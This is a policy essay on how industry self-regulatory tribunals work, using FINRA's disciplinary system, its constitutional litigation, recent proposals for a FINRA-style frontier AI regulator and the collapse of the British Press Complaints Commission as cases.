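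In October 2024 the PMCPA also introduced an abridged procedure for simpler cases, with half the usual charges. Only five complaints went through it in 2025, and the PMCPA now proposes to use it more widely. It considered dropping complaints about employees' personal social media posts if the company removed the post within 48 hours, but decided against this, partly because a post has most of its effect in its first 48 hours.

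The PMCPA's time limit on complaints is more contentious. Since June 2025 it has generally declined complaints about activity more than two years old, or six months old for social media, except in exceptional circumstances such as a risk to patients. It argues that old cases take staff away from current ones, and by August 2026 it had declined only three complaints under the policy. However, in May 2025 the PMCPA announced in *Case ruled in breach of Clause 2* (2025) that Pfizer had promoted an unlicensed vaccine in 2020, including to the public on Twitter. That complaint dates from April 2024, so the PMCPA might well have declined it under the new policy.

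The consultation closed in September 2026, and the PMCPA hopes to bring in the new rules in early 2027. They would speed up cases and make it harder for companies to leave during a case, but they include no fines and keep the PMCPA inside the ABPI. The rules also need approval from the ABPI's board and from a general meeting of its members, the companies whose conduct the PMCPA judges.

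## The case for legal backing: how FINRA disciplines brokers

Novo Nordisk could have left the British drug code and gone on selling its medicines. An American stockbroking firm that leaves FINRA or is expelled more or less loses its business, because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member.

People who value industry expertise but distrust voluntary codes tend to like this arrangement. They want membership to be compulsory and a public agency to review the body's rulings, because a company that can't leave has little other protection against a bad ruling. The industry can still do most of the daily work. FINRA argues in its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) that it draws on its members' expertise and costs taxpayers nothing, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets,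 sets broad policy and oversees it.

Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing (Thomas, 2026). Thomas's paper, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, is one of several recent proposals to copy the model for AI.

### How membership became compulsory

Stock exchanges disciplined their own members long before a federal regulator existed, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left much of that job to them. Brokers who traded outside the exchanges had no comparable body. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed them to form associations that would register with the SEC and police their own members, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year.

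The government meant to stay in the background. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, said it would keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned" and hope never to use it. NASD membership was voluntary at first, but members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, which made staying out expensive. Later, brokers could stay out only if they accepted direct supervision by the SEC, and Congress ended that option in 1983.

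By then the SEC did much more than hold power in reserve. A Cato Institute essay on FINRA and AI traces the change to gaps between what the industry bodies were doing and what regulation required. Congress responded in 1975 by requiring SEC approval or review of more of their rules and disciplinary decisions. The SEC also gained more power to write its own requirements and enforce federal law directly. It can now "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulatory organization it supervises, although Thomas says it rarely edits them. Lawyers call this gradual shift of control the federalization of self-regulation.

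In 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to police the dealers who dominated the Nasdaq stock market, and required it to give outsiders a larger role in its governance. NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms. FINRA now oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 630,000 individuals.

This history makes it harder to argue for a fixed division of labour between an industry and its regulator. The securities industry started with a private body that a government agency supervised loosely, and the agency tightened its supervision each time the private body fell short.

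### How a disciplinary case runs

Suppose a broker trades a retired customer's account excessively to earn commissions. FINRA might learn of this from a complaint, its surveillance of trading or an inspection, so it doesn't have to wait for a rival to notice. In 2025 it carried out 970 risk-based examinations of member firms and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations that had a specific cause.

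FINRA's staff can then use Rule 8210, which requires member firms and the people who work for them to hand over documents and give testimony. FINRA cannot subpoena outsiders, so a bank or a customer can decline to help. But a broker who ignores a request will normally be barred from the industry for that alone. He also can't safely refuse on the ground that his answers might incriminate him, because courts have generally treated FINRA as a private body, to which the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination does not apply. The advertising and drug tribunals have no comparable power.

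Most cases settle. In a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent, the broker accepts FINRA's findings, usually without admitting or denying them, agrees to a sanction and gives up the right to a hearing and an appeal.

If a broker won't settle, FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint and must prove it on the balance of probabilities before a panel of three. A hearing officer, a FINRA lawyer separate from the enforcement staff, presides. The other two panellists normally work in the brokerage industry or have retired from it, so the industry usually has two of the three votes at the first hearing. The British drug industry's Appeal Board, by contrast, must have a majority of independent members whenever it sits.

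Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee that includes people from outside the industry. The council can reduce or increase a sanction. An appeal typically puts the disciplinary action on hold until the council decides, as a federal court in North Carolina explained in *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026).

FINRA must notify the SEC of any final sanction. The SEC can review the sanction at the broker's request or on its own initiative, and may affirm, modify or set it aside. The broker can then appeal to a federal appeals court. Under the statute, an appeal to the SEC does not automatically suspend the punishment. FINRA's own rules pause fines and suspensions during SEC review but leave bars and expulsions in force, so the heaviest penalties take effect before anyone in government has examined them. This became the central problem in the constitutional litigation.

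FINRA enforces federal securities law and its own rulebook, which the SEC has to approve. Some of the rules are vague. Rule 2010, for example, requires firms to observe "high standards of commercial honor", which sounds no easier to judge than most AI safety pledges, but decades of rulings, many of them reviewed by the SEC, have given the phrase a usable meaning. Brokers have to follow FINRA's rules whether or not they agree with them, whereas AI safety pledges are promises that developers chose to make. A similar body for AI developers would first need somebody to turn those pledges into rules.

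Disciplining the broker doesn't directly get the retired customer her money back. A disciplinary panel can order restitution, but a customer who wants compensation normally files a claim in the arbitration service that FINRA also runs. Arbitrators decide whether the broker or the firm owes her damages, not whether the broker should keep his registration, and they usually don't have to explain their award. A broker can lose an arbitration and keep working if he pays, and FINRA can discipline a broker whose customers never made a claim. People who cite FINRA as a model for AI tribunals presumably mean the disciplinary process.

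### Sanctions and how often FINRA uses them

FINRA can censure or fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it. It can also fine or suspend individuals, or bar them from working for any member firm, which in practice forces them to change careers.

In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people, suspended 235 people and four firms, and expelled one firm. It also ordered $17.1 million in restitution. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts the year's fines at $74.2 million, excluding $3.4 million in improper gains that offenders had to give up. For comparison, the British drug industry's association suspended one company between 2017 and 2023.

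Counts of FINRA's disciplinary actions differ by source. FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 730 new actions in 2024, including settlements, minor rule violations and some matters FINRA handled for stock exchanges. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, working from FINRA's monthly reports, news releases and databases, counted 552 actions in 2024 and 431 in 2025, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. By the firm's count, fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 in 2024 to ten in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

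FINRA imposes its most severe penalties far more often on individuals than on firms. From 2020 to 2025, it expelled 20 firms and barred almost 1,300 individuals, according to its published figures. Expelling a large firm would hurt its customers and employees as well as the managers responsible, while barring a broker does very little harm to the market. FINRA's record clearly shows that a private body with legal backing can end careers, but it is weaker evidence that such a body would shut down a major company.

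### Who controls FINRA

FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to Thomas. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with an industry member, while industry governors must have a current or recent association with one. Firms of different sizes elect some of the industry governors. The board approves the budget and major financial decisions, and only the SEC can make it change its decisions.

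Critics who suspect that FINRA is too close to the industry can cite plenty of evidence. Members pay most of its costs, sit on its committees and help judge its cases. In 2025 the board gave member firms $150 million in rebates, and FINRA reported that its fees were the lowest in 15 years as a share of members' revenue. An analysis quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) described the 2025 enforcement figures as "a significant reining-in".

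FINRA issued the rebates because it is a non-profit that aims to break even over time, and heavy trading brought in more fees than it expected. Falling case numbers are ambiguous because FINRA has been encouraging firms to fix some problems informally before they lead to formal action.

The complaint about favouritism is harder to assess. Executives of small firms, those with 150 or fewer registered representatives, have long complained privately that FINRA targets them because they can't afford to fight. According to the same InvestmentNews article, small firms still attract plenty of FINRA's attention even as its actions against firms decline. That attention may partly reflect where the worst conduct happens, or which firms can afford good compliance departments. A public majority on the board doesn't settle the matter, because a board doesn't choose which firms to investigate day to day.

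The defenders' better answer is that the SEC can bring its own cases against brokers when FINRA does not, which gives FINRA a reason to act first. Thomas relies on the same mechanism in his design for AI, and adds that companies will want the body to scrutinise their rivals. But the SEC is subject to political control, and an agency that has lost interest in enforcement is unlikely to push a private body to do more.

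Fines raise the opposite worry, that FINRA might punish firms to fund itself. FINRA responds that its operating budget assumes no income from fines, that staff pay does not depend on them, and that its board may spend the money only on four listed purposes. These include better technology for oversight and training for FINRA's staff. In 2025 FINRA spent $84.9 million on eligible projects and paid for most of it with fines, so it did draw less from its reserves. But the sum is small beside expenses of about $1.7 billion, and it seems unlikely to drive decisions about individual cases.

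### Alpine Securities and the constitutional challenge

Other critics think FINRA has too much power and too little supervision. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let a private body help run a regulatory programme only if a government agency keeps ultimate control.

FINRA is vulnerable to this argument because it also insists that it is private. A government agency must respect constitutional rights in its proceedings, including due process, and the president or another authorised official must appoint its officers. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a group that litigates against federal agencies, objects that FINRA claims the freedom of a private company while using government powers. In *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), the group's lawyer Russ Ryan said that FINRA "cannot claim to be both".

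FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, of misappropriating more than $54.5 million from customers through excessive fees and misuse of funds, and tried to expel it. Because FINRA used an expedited process, the expulsion could have taken effect before the SEC considered whether it was justified. Alpine sued to stop the proceeding, arguing that FINRA's enforcement powers were unconstitutional.

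In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the merits of the decision or Alpine had let the time for seeking review run out. The judges concluded that FINRA probably could not expel any firm sooner. A brokerage that has to close at once may have nothing left to save by the time the SEC rules in its favour, so an immediate expulsion would in effect give FINRA the final word. The court otherwise let the disciplinary proceeding continue. It didn't decide whether FINRA as a whole was constitutional, because the case had reached it on a request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party during a lawsuit.

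Alpine Securities (2025) asked the Supreme Court to consider the wider question, including FINRA's "unfettered prosecutorial discretion". The Court declined (Carlton Fields, *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine’s Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*). The case returned to the federal trial court in Washington, where Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts in April 2026. She held that FINRA is a private entity under sufficient SEC oversight (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). The remaining claim, that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury, belonged in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). Alpine plans to appeal (Financial Planning, *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

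FINRA has thus won most of the argument so far, but it has to maintain both that it is private and that the SEC supervises it closely enough, and these positions are in tension. In the earlier case *Kim*, another Washington judge treated FINRA as private partly because public officials do not appoint its board, it funds itself, and no agency compels it to act, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling Just Yet*. Anyone arguing that the SEC supervises FINRA too loosely would cite much the same facts.

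Several other challenges were moving through the courts in 2026. The jury argument comes from *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court held that people the SEC accuses of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when it seeks civil penalties. Eric Smith, the owner of a financial consulting firm, tried to extend this right to FINRA, which had barred him from the industry and ordered him to pay $130,000 in restitution. The Sixth Circuit appeals court rejected his challenge on procedural grounds in March because he had not raised the issue with the SEC first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Finra Sanctions Upheld Against Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026). His lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance said in *NCLA Seeks Sixth Circuit Rehearing of Jury-Trial Challenge Against SEC and FINRA* (2026) that most of the panel had nevertheless recognised a likely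 violation of his rights. The court refused a rehearing in July. In October a broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a similar challenge, arguing that taking constitutional objections to the SEC first was "futile", according to Corso's *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (2026).

*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), by a lawyer at the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, makes a different argument, that FINRA's staff enforce federal law without the appointment the Constitution requires of federal officers. If a court agreed, closer SEC review would not save FINRA, because the people conducting its hearings would still lack a valid appointment. The foundation made this argument to the D.C. Circuit in July 2026.

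In Delaware, Boustead Securities and others want to halt a pending disciplinary case. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) describes their claim that a public FINRA complaint can cut a firm off from the market before the SEC is involved. The worry seems reasonable even if their legal theory fails. An advertiser in a National Advertising Division case doesn't face this problem, because the proceedings stay confidential until there is a decision.

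### The cost of government review

Supervision is already slow, which counts against adding more of it where it is weak. According to the New Civil Liberties Alliance, Frank Black and his North Carolina securities firm spent ten years in disciplinary proceedings and appeals over sanctions of a little more than $70,000. FINRA took four years to investigate and penalise them, the SEC took four more to decide their appeal, and a second round took another two.

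In *NCLA to D.C. Circuit* (2026), the group complains that Lek Securities also waited ten years for the SEC to rule on its appeal, in that case against New York Stock Exchange sanctions. *DC Circ. Doubts SEC Delay Harmed Lek Securities* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the judges who heard the case in October seemed unimpressed by the argument that the delay had harmed the firm. A campaigning group selected these cases, so they are weak evidence of the typical wait, but they do show that nothing in the system reliably prevents a very long one.

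The Cato Institute essay argues that with too little government control, a private body exercises public power without answering for it, and with too much, it takes on the procedures and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Under the *Alpine* ruling, for example, a firm that FINRA accuses of taking tens of millions of dollars from its customers can now keep its membership until the SEC has reviewed the expulsion, however long that takes.

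## Proposals for a FINRA-style body for frontier AI

In less than three months of 2026, the idea of copying FINRA for AI went from a law student's essay to a plan under review by the White House chief of staff. In April, Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that developers skimp on safety because their rivals do, and that only rules binding all of them would stop this. His example was Anthropic, which had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". A tribunal that judged voluntary pledges could not have acted, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge instead of breaking it. Thomas wanted a new federal agency to recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the body that writes and enforces the rules, and Congress to make membership compulsory.

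Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) took up the idea in June, proposing a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) with industry backing and federal oversight. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, favoured a government body, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, as the main federal safety institution.

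Meanwhile the government was intervening ad hoc. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the interventions excessive. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more predictable approach. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for an industry-funded "Standards Body", modelled on FINRA, that would test models before release. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the proposal and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had generally opposed anything like licensing, saw merit in it.

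Within days Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's reprint of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and it was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what it would test or what the SEC would do. The accord that Trump signed in September does not create a regulator.

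### How each design would judge a company

Too little is public about the Bessent plan to compare it with the other three designs. The table sets those out, using the fuller version that Thomas published at the end of July.

| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, until a test of capability replaces that threshold | Developers of frontier models, possibly with the same initial threshold | Developers whose models reach set benchmarks; voluntary at first |
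| Board | Independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three | Independent directors and industry representatives, in no stated proportion | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives |
| Who finds the facts | The body's own enforcement staff | Outside auditors under contract to the developer | The body's testers, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
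| Who rules | A formal hearing, if settlement fails | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sanctions | Extra testing or monitoring; the supervising agency handles suspensions and large fines | Not specified | A model that fails cannot launch in the United States, once testing is compulsory |
| Appeals | The body's board, then the supervising agency, then a federal court | Not specified | Not specified |

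The designs would treat the same accusation quite differently. Suppose again that a developer promised to let outside experts test each model and then released one without letting them test it.

Google's proposal comes closest to judging the pledge itself. Each developer would publish a safety framework, follow it, and attest that it had done so before it released a materially new model. An auditor would check once a year, but would work from a predefined set of documents, such as developers' published reports on their models, and might never see that the testing hadn't happened. If the auditor did notice, the company could present a plan to correct the problem before the report became final. The final report would go to the FARO in confidence, so neither the former employee who complained nor the public would learn the result. Google does not say what the FARO would do with a bad report.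 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

Under Hassabis's proposal, a broken safety pledge might not matter. Developers would hand over models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous capabilities and signs of deception. A model that passed could go on sale even if its developer had broken its pledges. This may well be better for safety than enforcing pledges, since the body would examine the model directly, but it is closer to product approval than to a tribunal.

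Only Thomas describes how a disputed case would run, and he calls enforcement "the least developed component" of the proposals so far. In his design, enforcement staff who play no part in writing the tests would audit developers from the selection of training data to monitoring after release, including for models used only internally. If a company disputed a possible violation, the two sides would enter a settlement process aimed at fixing the problem. The rare cases that couldn't be settled would go to formal hearings, and the loser could appeal three times.

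The missing tests in the example would therefore be a breach only if the body had turned the promise into a rule, as FINRA's rulebook does for brokers. Thomas also doesn't say who would sit on the first hearing panel. The board that approved the rule would also hear the first appeal.

Thomas changed his mind on two points between April and July. He first proposed giving every member company a seat on the board, but later preferred that the companies elect a limited number of representatives, so that no single firm could easily push through rules that suited it. A new governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. In April he also proposed that the industry body suspend models, impose fines and, in extreme cases, bar a company from operating. By July he expected it to leave suspensions and substantial fines to the supervising agency, which could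 sanction the body for failing to enforce.

His funding proposal resembles the British advertising levy. Companies that sell computing power would pay an assessment and pass the cost on to their customers, so no developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. The separation would be weaker than in advertising, though, because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop models.

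### Ball's alternative: competing private regulators

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, had already proposed several private regulators instead of a single industry body in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license the regulators, each of which would need technical and legal credibility and demonstrated independence from the industry. A developer could choose one of them or none. The regulator would publish standards, audit the developer every year and certify it if it met the standards.

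Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. A regulator could revoke this protection if a developer stopped complying, and it would also lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could withdraw the licence of a regulator that ignored violations. Ball wants competition among regulators because nobody yet knows which approach to governing AI works best.

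The scheme needs no compulsory membership. Losing the protection could be expensive, but losing it works as a sanction only on companies that fear lawsuits. Thomas points out that developers will discount liability for a catastrophe, since the damages would exceed anything they could pay. Liability for ordinary fraud or a moderately damaging cyberattack might worry them more.

Competition also tempts developers to choose the most lenient regulator. Ball's answer is that the commission could revoke a regulator's licence. Every developer that the regulator had certified would then presumably need a new regulator, so careful companies would have a reason to avoid careless regulators. Thomas replies that this pressure weakens when a regulator has few members, and that requiring a minimum number would produce something very like the single body he prefers. He seems right about this, since there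 are perhaps a dozen frontier developers to divide among the regulators.

### The constitutional objection

Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation thinks the way FINRA's staff are appointed is flawed, and that the same flaw rules out an AI version. He adds that "the presidency can't be privatized" and that the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises executive power.

This conflicts with the main reason Thomas gives for using a private body. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so Thomas proposes a non-profit board that only its own members could remove. The protection from the president that Thomas wants is what Morgan thinks makes the board unlawful. Closer supervision can't fully resolve the conflict, because the more control the president has over the board, the less independent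 it is.

Other supporters would give the private body less power. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, recommends that lawmakers "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". The private body would test models, investigate failures and recommend action, while a federal agency could rewrite its rules and would review serious sanctions before they took effect. Hoefer notes that FINRA changed its own rules after the *Alpine* decision. He also proposes that any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renews it. His version answers the complaint that nobody in government checks the private body's decisions, but Morgan's argument might still apply to its investigators.

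The Cato Institute essay argues that a body able to block a model worth billions of dollars would come under increasing federal control, as FINRA has. It therefore proposes several specialised private evaluators, each answering to an agency that already knows the field. One for cybersecurity might report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The evaluators would write standards and run tests. A federal agency would make any decision to compel disclosure, punish a company or suspend a model, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect.

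This design would probably hold up best in court, but it gives up much of what makes FINRA a tribunal, because the private bodies would give expert evidence and the government would decide the cases. It would also be awkward for a case that crossed fields, such as one against a company that switched off monitoring for all its models.

### The record of financial self-regulation and other design risks

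Some critics are less concerned with the Constitution than with FINRA's results. In *Financial Crises Teach Us* (September 2026), Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute draws on the history of financial crises. He accepts that a self-regulatory organization could be part of AI regulation but never all of it, and he worries about locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents at the public's expense.

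Kahn collects more specific complaints. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one periodically than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms as "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to high-risk firms, although SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG isn't a neutral observer, since it advises securities litigation firms, but the fact that FINRA restricted no firms is still hard to dismiss.

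Thomas replies that old institutions have at least had their failures exposed and sometimes fixed. For example, FINRA set up a whistleblower office after Bernie Madoff's fraud. He adds that an agency could watch a dozen AI developers much more closely than FINRA can watch thousands of brokerages. But he concedes that each developer would have outsized political influence. Google might try to lobby its way out of a case, which a small brokerage can't do with FINRA.

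In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, former officials and policy researchers Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. They would use only money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", but would let developers fund shared testing equipment. They would also tie developers' funding to multiyear access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. Developers currently grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements.

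Two of their other points matter especially for a tribunal. The first is that measurement is still poor, because benchmarks go out of date and test results carry unreported uncertainty. A developer accused of releasing a model above a danger threshold could therefore often dispute the measurement in good faith. Second, they suggest certifying a company's processes and continuing to monitor it. This would give an adjudicator a firmer basis for a ruling, because it is easier to establish whether a company ran a test than what the test proved.

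Secrecy is the other problem. They write that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset, but that tests of a model's ability to design weapons would do so routinely. They propose three tiers: public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details. A tribunal that followed this scheme could publish the outcome of a case, but perhaps not enough of its reasoning for other companies to learn from, and in advertising that learning is much of a ruling's value.

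Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, raised a simpler concern about Hassabis's proposal. He told Kahn's readers, in effect, that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory. Hassabis says only that this could follow "quickly" once the tests prove effective.

### Who could supervise it

The SEC is the natural candidate if the main job is to supervise a private regulator, because it has more experience of that than any other agency. But Thomas notes that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. This would matter most on appeal. The SEC could check whether the body had followed a fair procedure, much as an English judge reviews an Advertising Standards Authority ruling. In *Alpine*, however, the court wanted the SEC to review the merits before an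 expulsion took effect. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, the SEC's inability to assess the evidence about a model would be a legal weakness as well as a practical one.

Thomas also finds fault with the other candidates. He thinks the Federal Trade Commission carries political baggage, the Treasury is too far from the technology, and the Energy Department would see every question as one about energy. In April he preferred a new agency, which would be the cleanest option but could take years to set up. By July he had settled on building the supervisor around the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He would separate the centre's model testing from the standards institute that houses it.

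Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Thomas suggests that the going rate for a high-quality AI engineer is about $1 million a year, so the budget would pay for roughly ten. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn, and his successor resigned after about three months. Most people who understand frontier models well have worked for a company that builds them, so a rule against hiring such people would leave very few candidates.

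The centre has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought reporting to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money. But it is a serious problem for a supervisor that hears appeals, because a company that lost its case might complain to the president's staff. Thomas expects any supervisor to follow the party in power, and would limit the damage by requiring it to give reasons, restricting the subjects on which it could rewrite rules and letting courts review disputes.

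The SEC knows how to supervise but can't currently judge the technical evidence, and the Commerce centre, which was set up to judge it, lacks the staff and independence to do so. Congress could fix the centre faster than it could teach the SEC to test models, but only if it funded the centre and protected its leadership.

### Legislation after the midterm elections

Compulsory membership would need an act of Congress. As a stopgap, Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary body with protection from antitrust liability, and then favour its members in federal purchasing.

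Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They take control in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for a compulsory risk-management framework for frontier developers, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 4 December 2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything he thinks might hinder the industry.

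None of the prominent proposals would create a FINRA-style body:

- The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June, would write the Commerce centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains. The centre would evaluate models and write voluntary standards.
- Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that calls for federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits before release (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).
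- Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to hold a federal charter, on the model of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that this is a framework and not yet a bill.
- Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill under which outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would regularly review developers.

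The proposals that have attracted attention would have government officials, independent auditors or courts do the judging. A minor bill might come closer to the FINRA model, since Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills by September.

Anthropic's draft bill would make halting a model depend on the danger it poses rather than on whether its developer kept its safety pledges. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably cause a disaster in the near future. The disaster would have to cause losses above $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape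 from its developer. A developer that had skipped its promised outside tests could keep selling the model unless the government could show a danger on that scale.

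## The case against industry judging itself: the British press

The plans for an AI version of FINRA mostly concern how much power the body should have. Some critics of self-regulation think more power would not help, because a body that its members fund, help to staff and are free to leave will rule against them on small matters but not when a ruling would seriously hurt them.

Members of a self-regulatory body can shape its remit and code without pressuring a judge, but their freedom to leave probably matters most. A body that loses its largest members can no longer claim to speak for the industry, so it has good reason to avoid rulings that might drive them out.

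British newspapers are the standard evidence against letting an industry judge itself. They have run their own complaints bodies since the 1950s, and one of them, the Press Complaints Commission (PCC), collapsed after it found little wrong at a newspaper whose staff had hacked people's voicemail on a large scale.

### How the Press Complaints Commission failed

The PCC was itself a reform, replacing the Press Council in 1991 (O'Callaghan 2013, *The Leveson Report*). After public anger at tabloid intrusion in the late 1980s, a government committee led by the lawyer David Calcutt had given the press one last chance to show that self-regulation could work. In 1993 Calcutt judged that the PCC had failed and recommended a statutory tribunal, but the government declined. *The Political Quarterly* describes a cycle in which successive inquiries recommended a more powerful and independent industry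 body, but the resulting changes still relied on self-regulation.

The PCC's membership looked fairly independent, with ten public members, including the chair, and seven editors by 2011. But a separate company, the Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF), set the PCC's remit and collected a voluntary levy from publishers, and newspaper and magazine executives made up PressBoF's board. According to PressBoF (2011), the industry had spent £33 million on the PCC in two decades, or less than £2 million a year.

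In 2007 a court jailed Clive Goodman, royal editor of the *News of the World*, and the private investigator Glenn Mulcaire for intercepting voicemail messages left for members of the royal household. The PCC asked the paper's new editor, Colin Myler, how this had happened. He replied that Goodman was the only member of staff involved. The PCC then issued six recommendations to the whole industry on how to prevent it from happening again.

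In July 2009 the *Guardian* reported that the owner of the *News of the World* had paid more than £1 million to settle cases that might have exposed other journalists. The *Guardian*'s reporter, Nick Davies, gave Parliament an email in which a junior reporter had sent Mulcaire a transcript of intercepted messages marked "for Neville", the first name of the *News of the World*'s chief reporter, Neville Thurlbeck.

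The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) opened a second inquiry to establish whether the *News of the World* had misled it and whether hacking was still going on. *PCC report on phone message tapping allegations* (2009) shows how little evidence it had. The PCC sent written questions to the paper's editor, Colin Myler, who answered that internal searches had found no evidence that anyone else was involved. The *Guardian*'s editor suggested asking the paper's owner for the documents the police held, and questioning Andy Coulson, who had edited the paper at the time of the hacking. The PCC does not list Coulson among those who gave it evidence, and it relied on what he had told a parliamentary committee. It also tried to reach a detective who had reportedly put the number of people involved at 6,000, but he never replied.

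In a November 2009 report, the PCC concluded that it had seen no new evidence against anyone beyond Goodman and Mulcaire, and that nothing suggested it had been materially misled. It added that the *Guardian*'s stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing" they had first received. The report ended by praising the value of "a non-statutory, flexible body such as the PCC".

The PCC had some excuse. Senior police officers had told Parliament much the same thing, and the police could seize documents, while the PCC could only ask for them. FINRA's power to demand records would have made a real difference. But without the evidence, the PCC could have said that it didn't know. Instead, it weighed the accused newspaper's assurances against the *Guardian*'s anonymous sources and sided with the newspaper, which is harder to explain by a lack of power.

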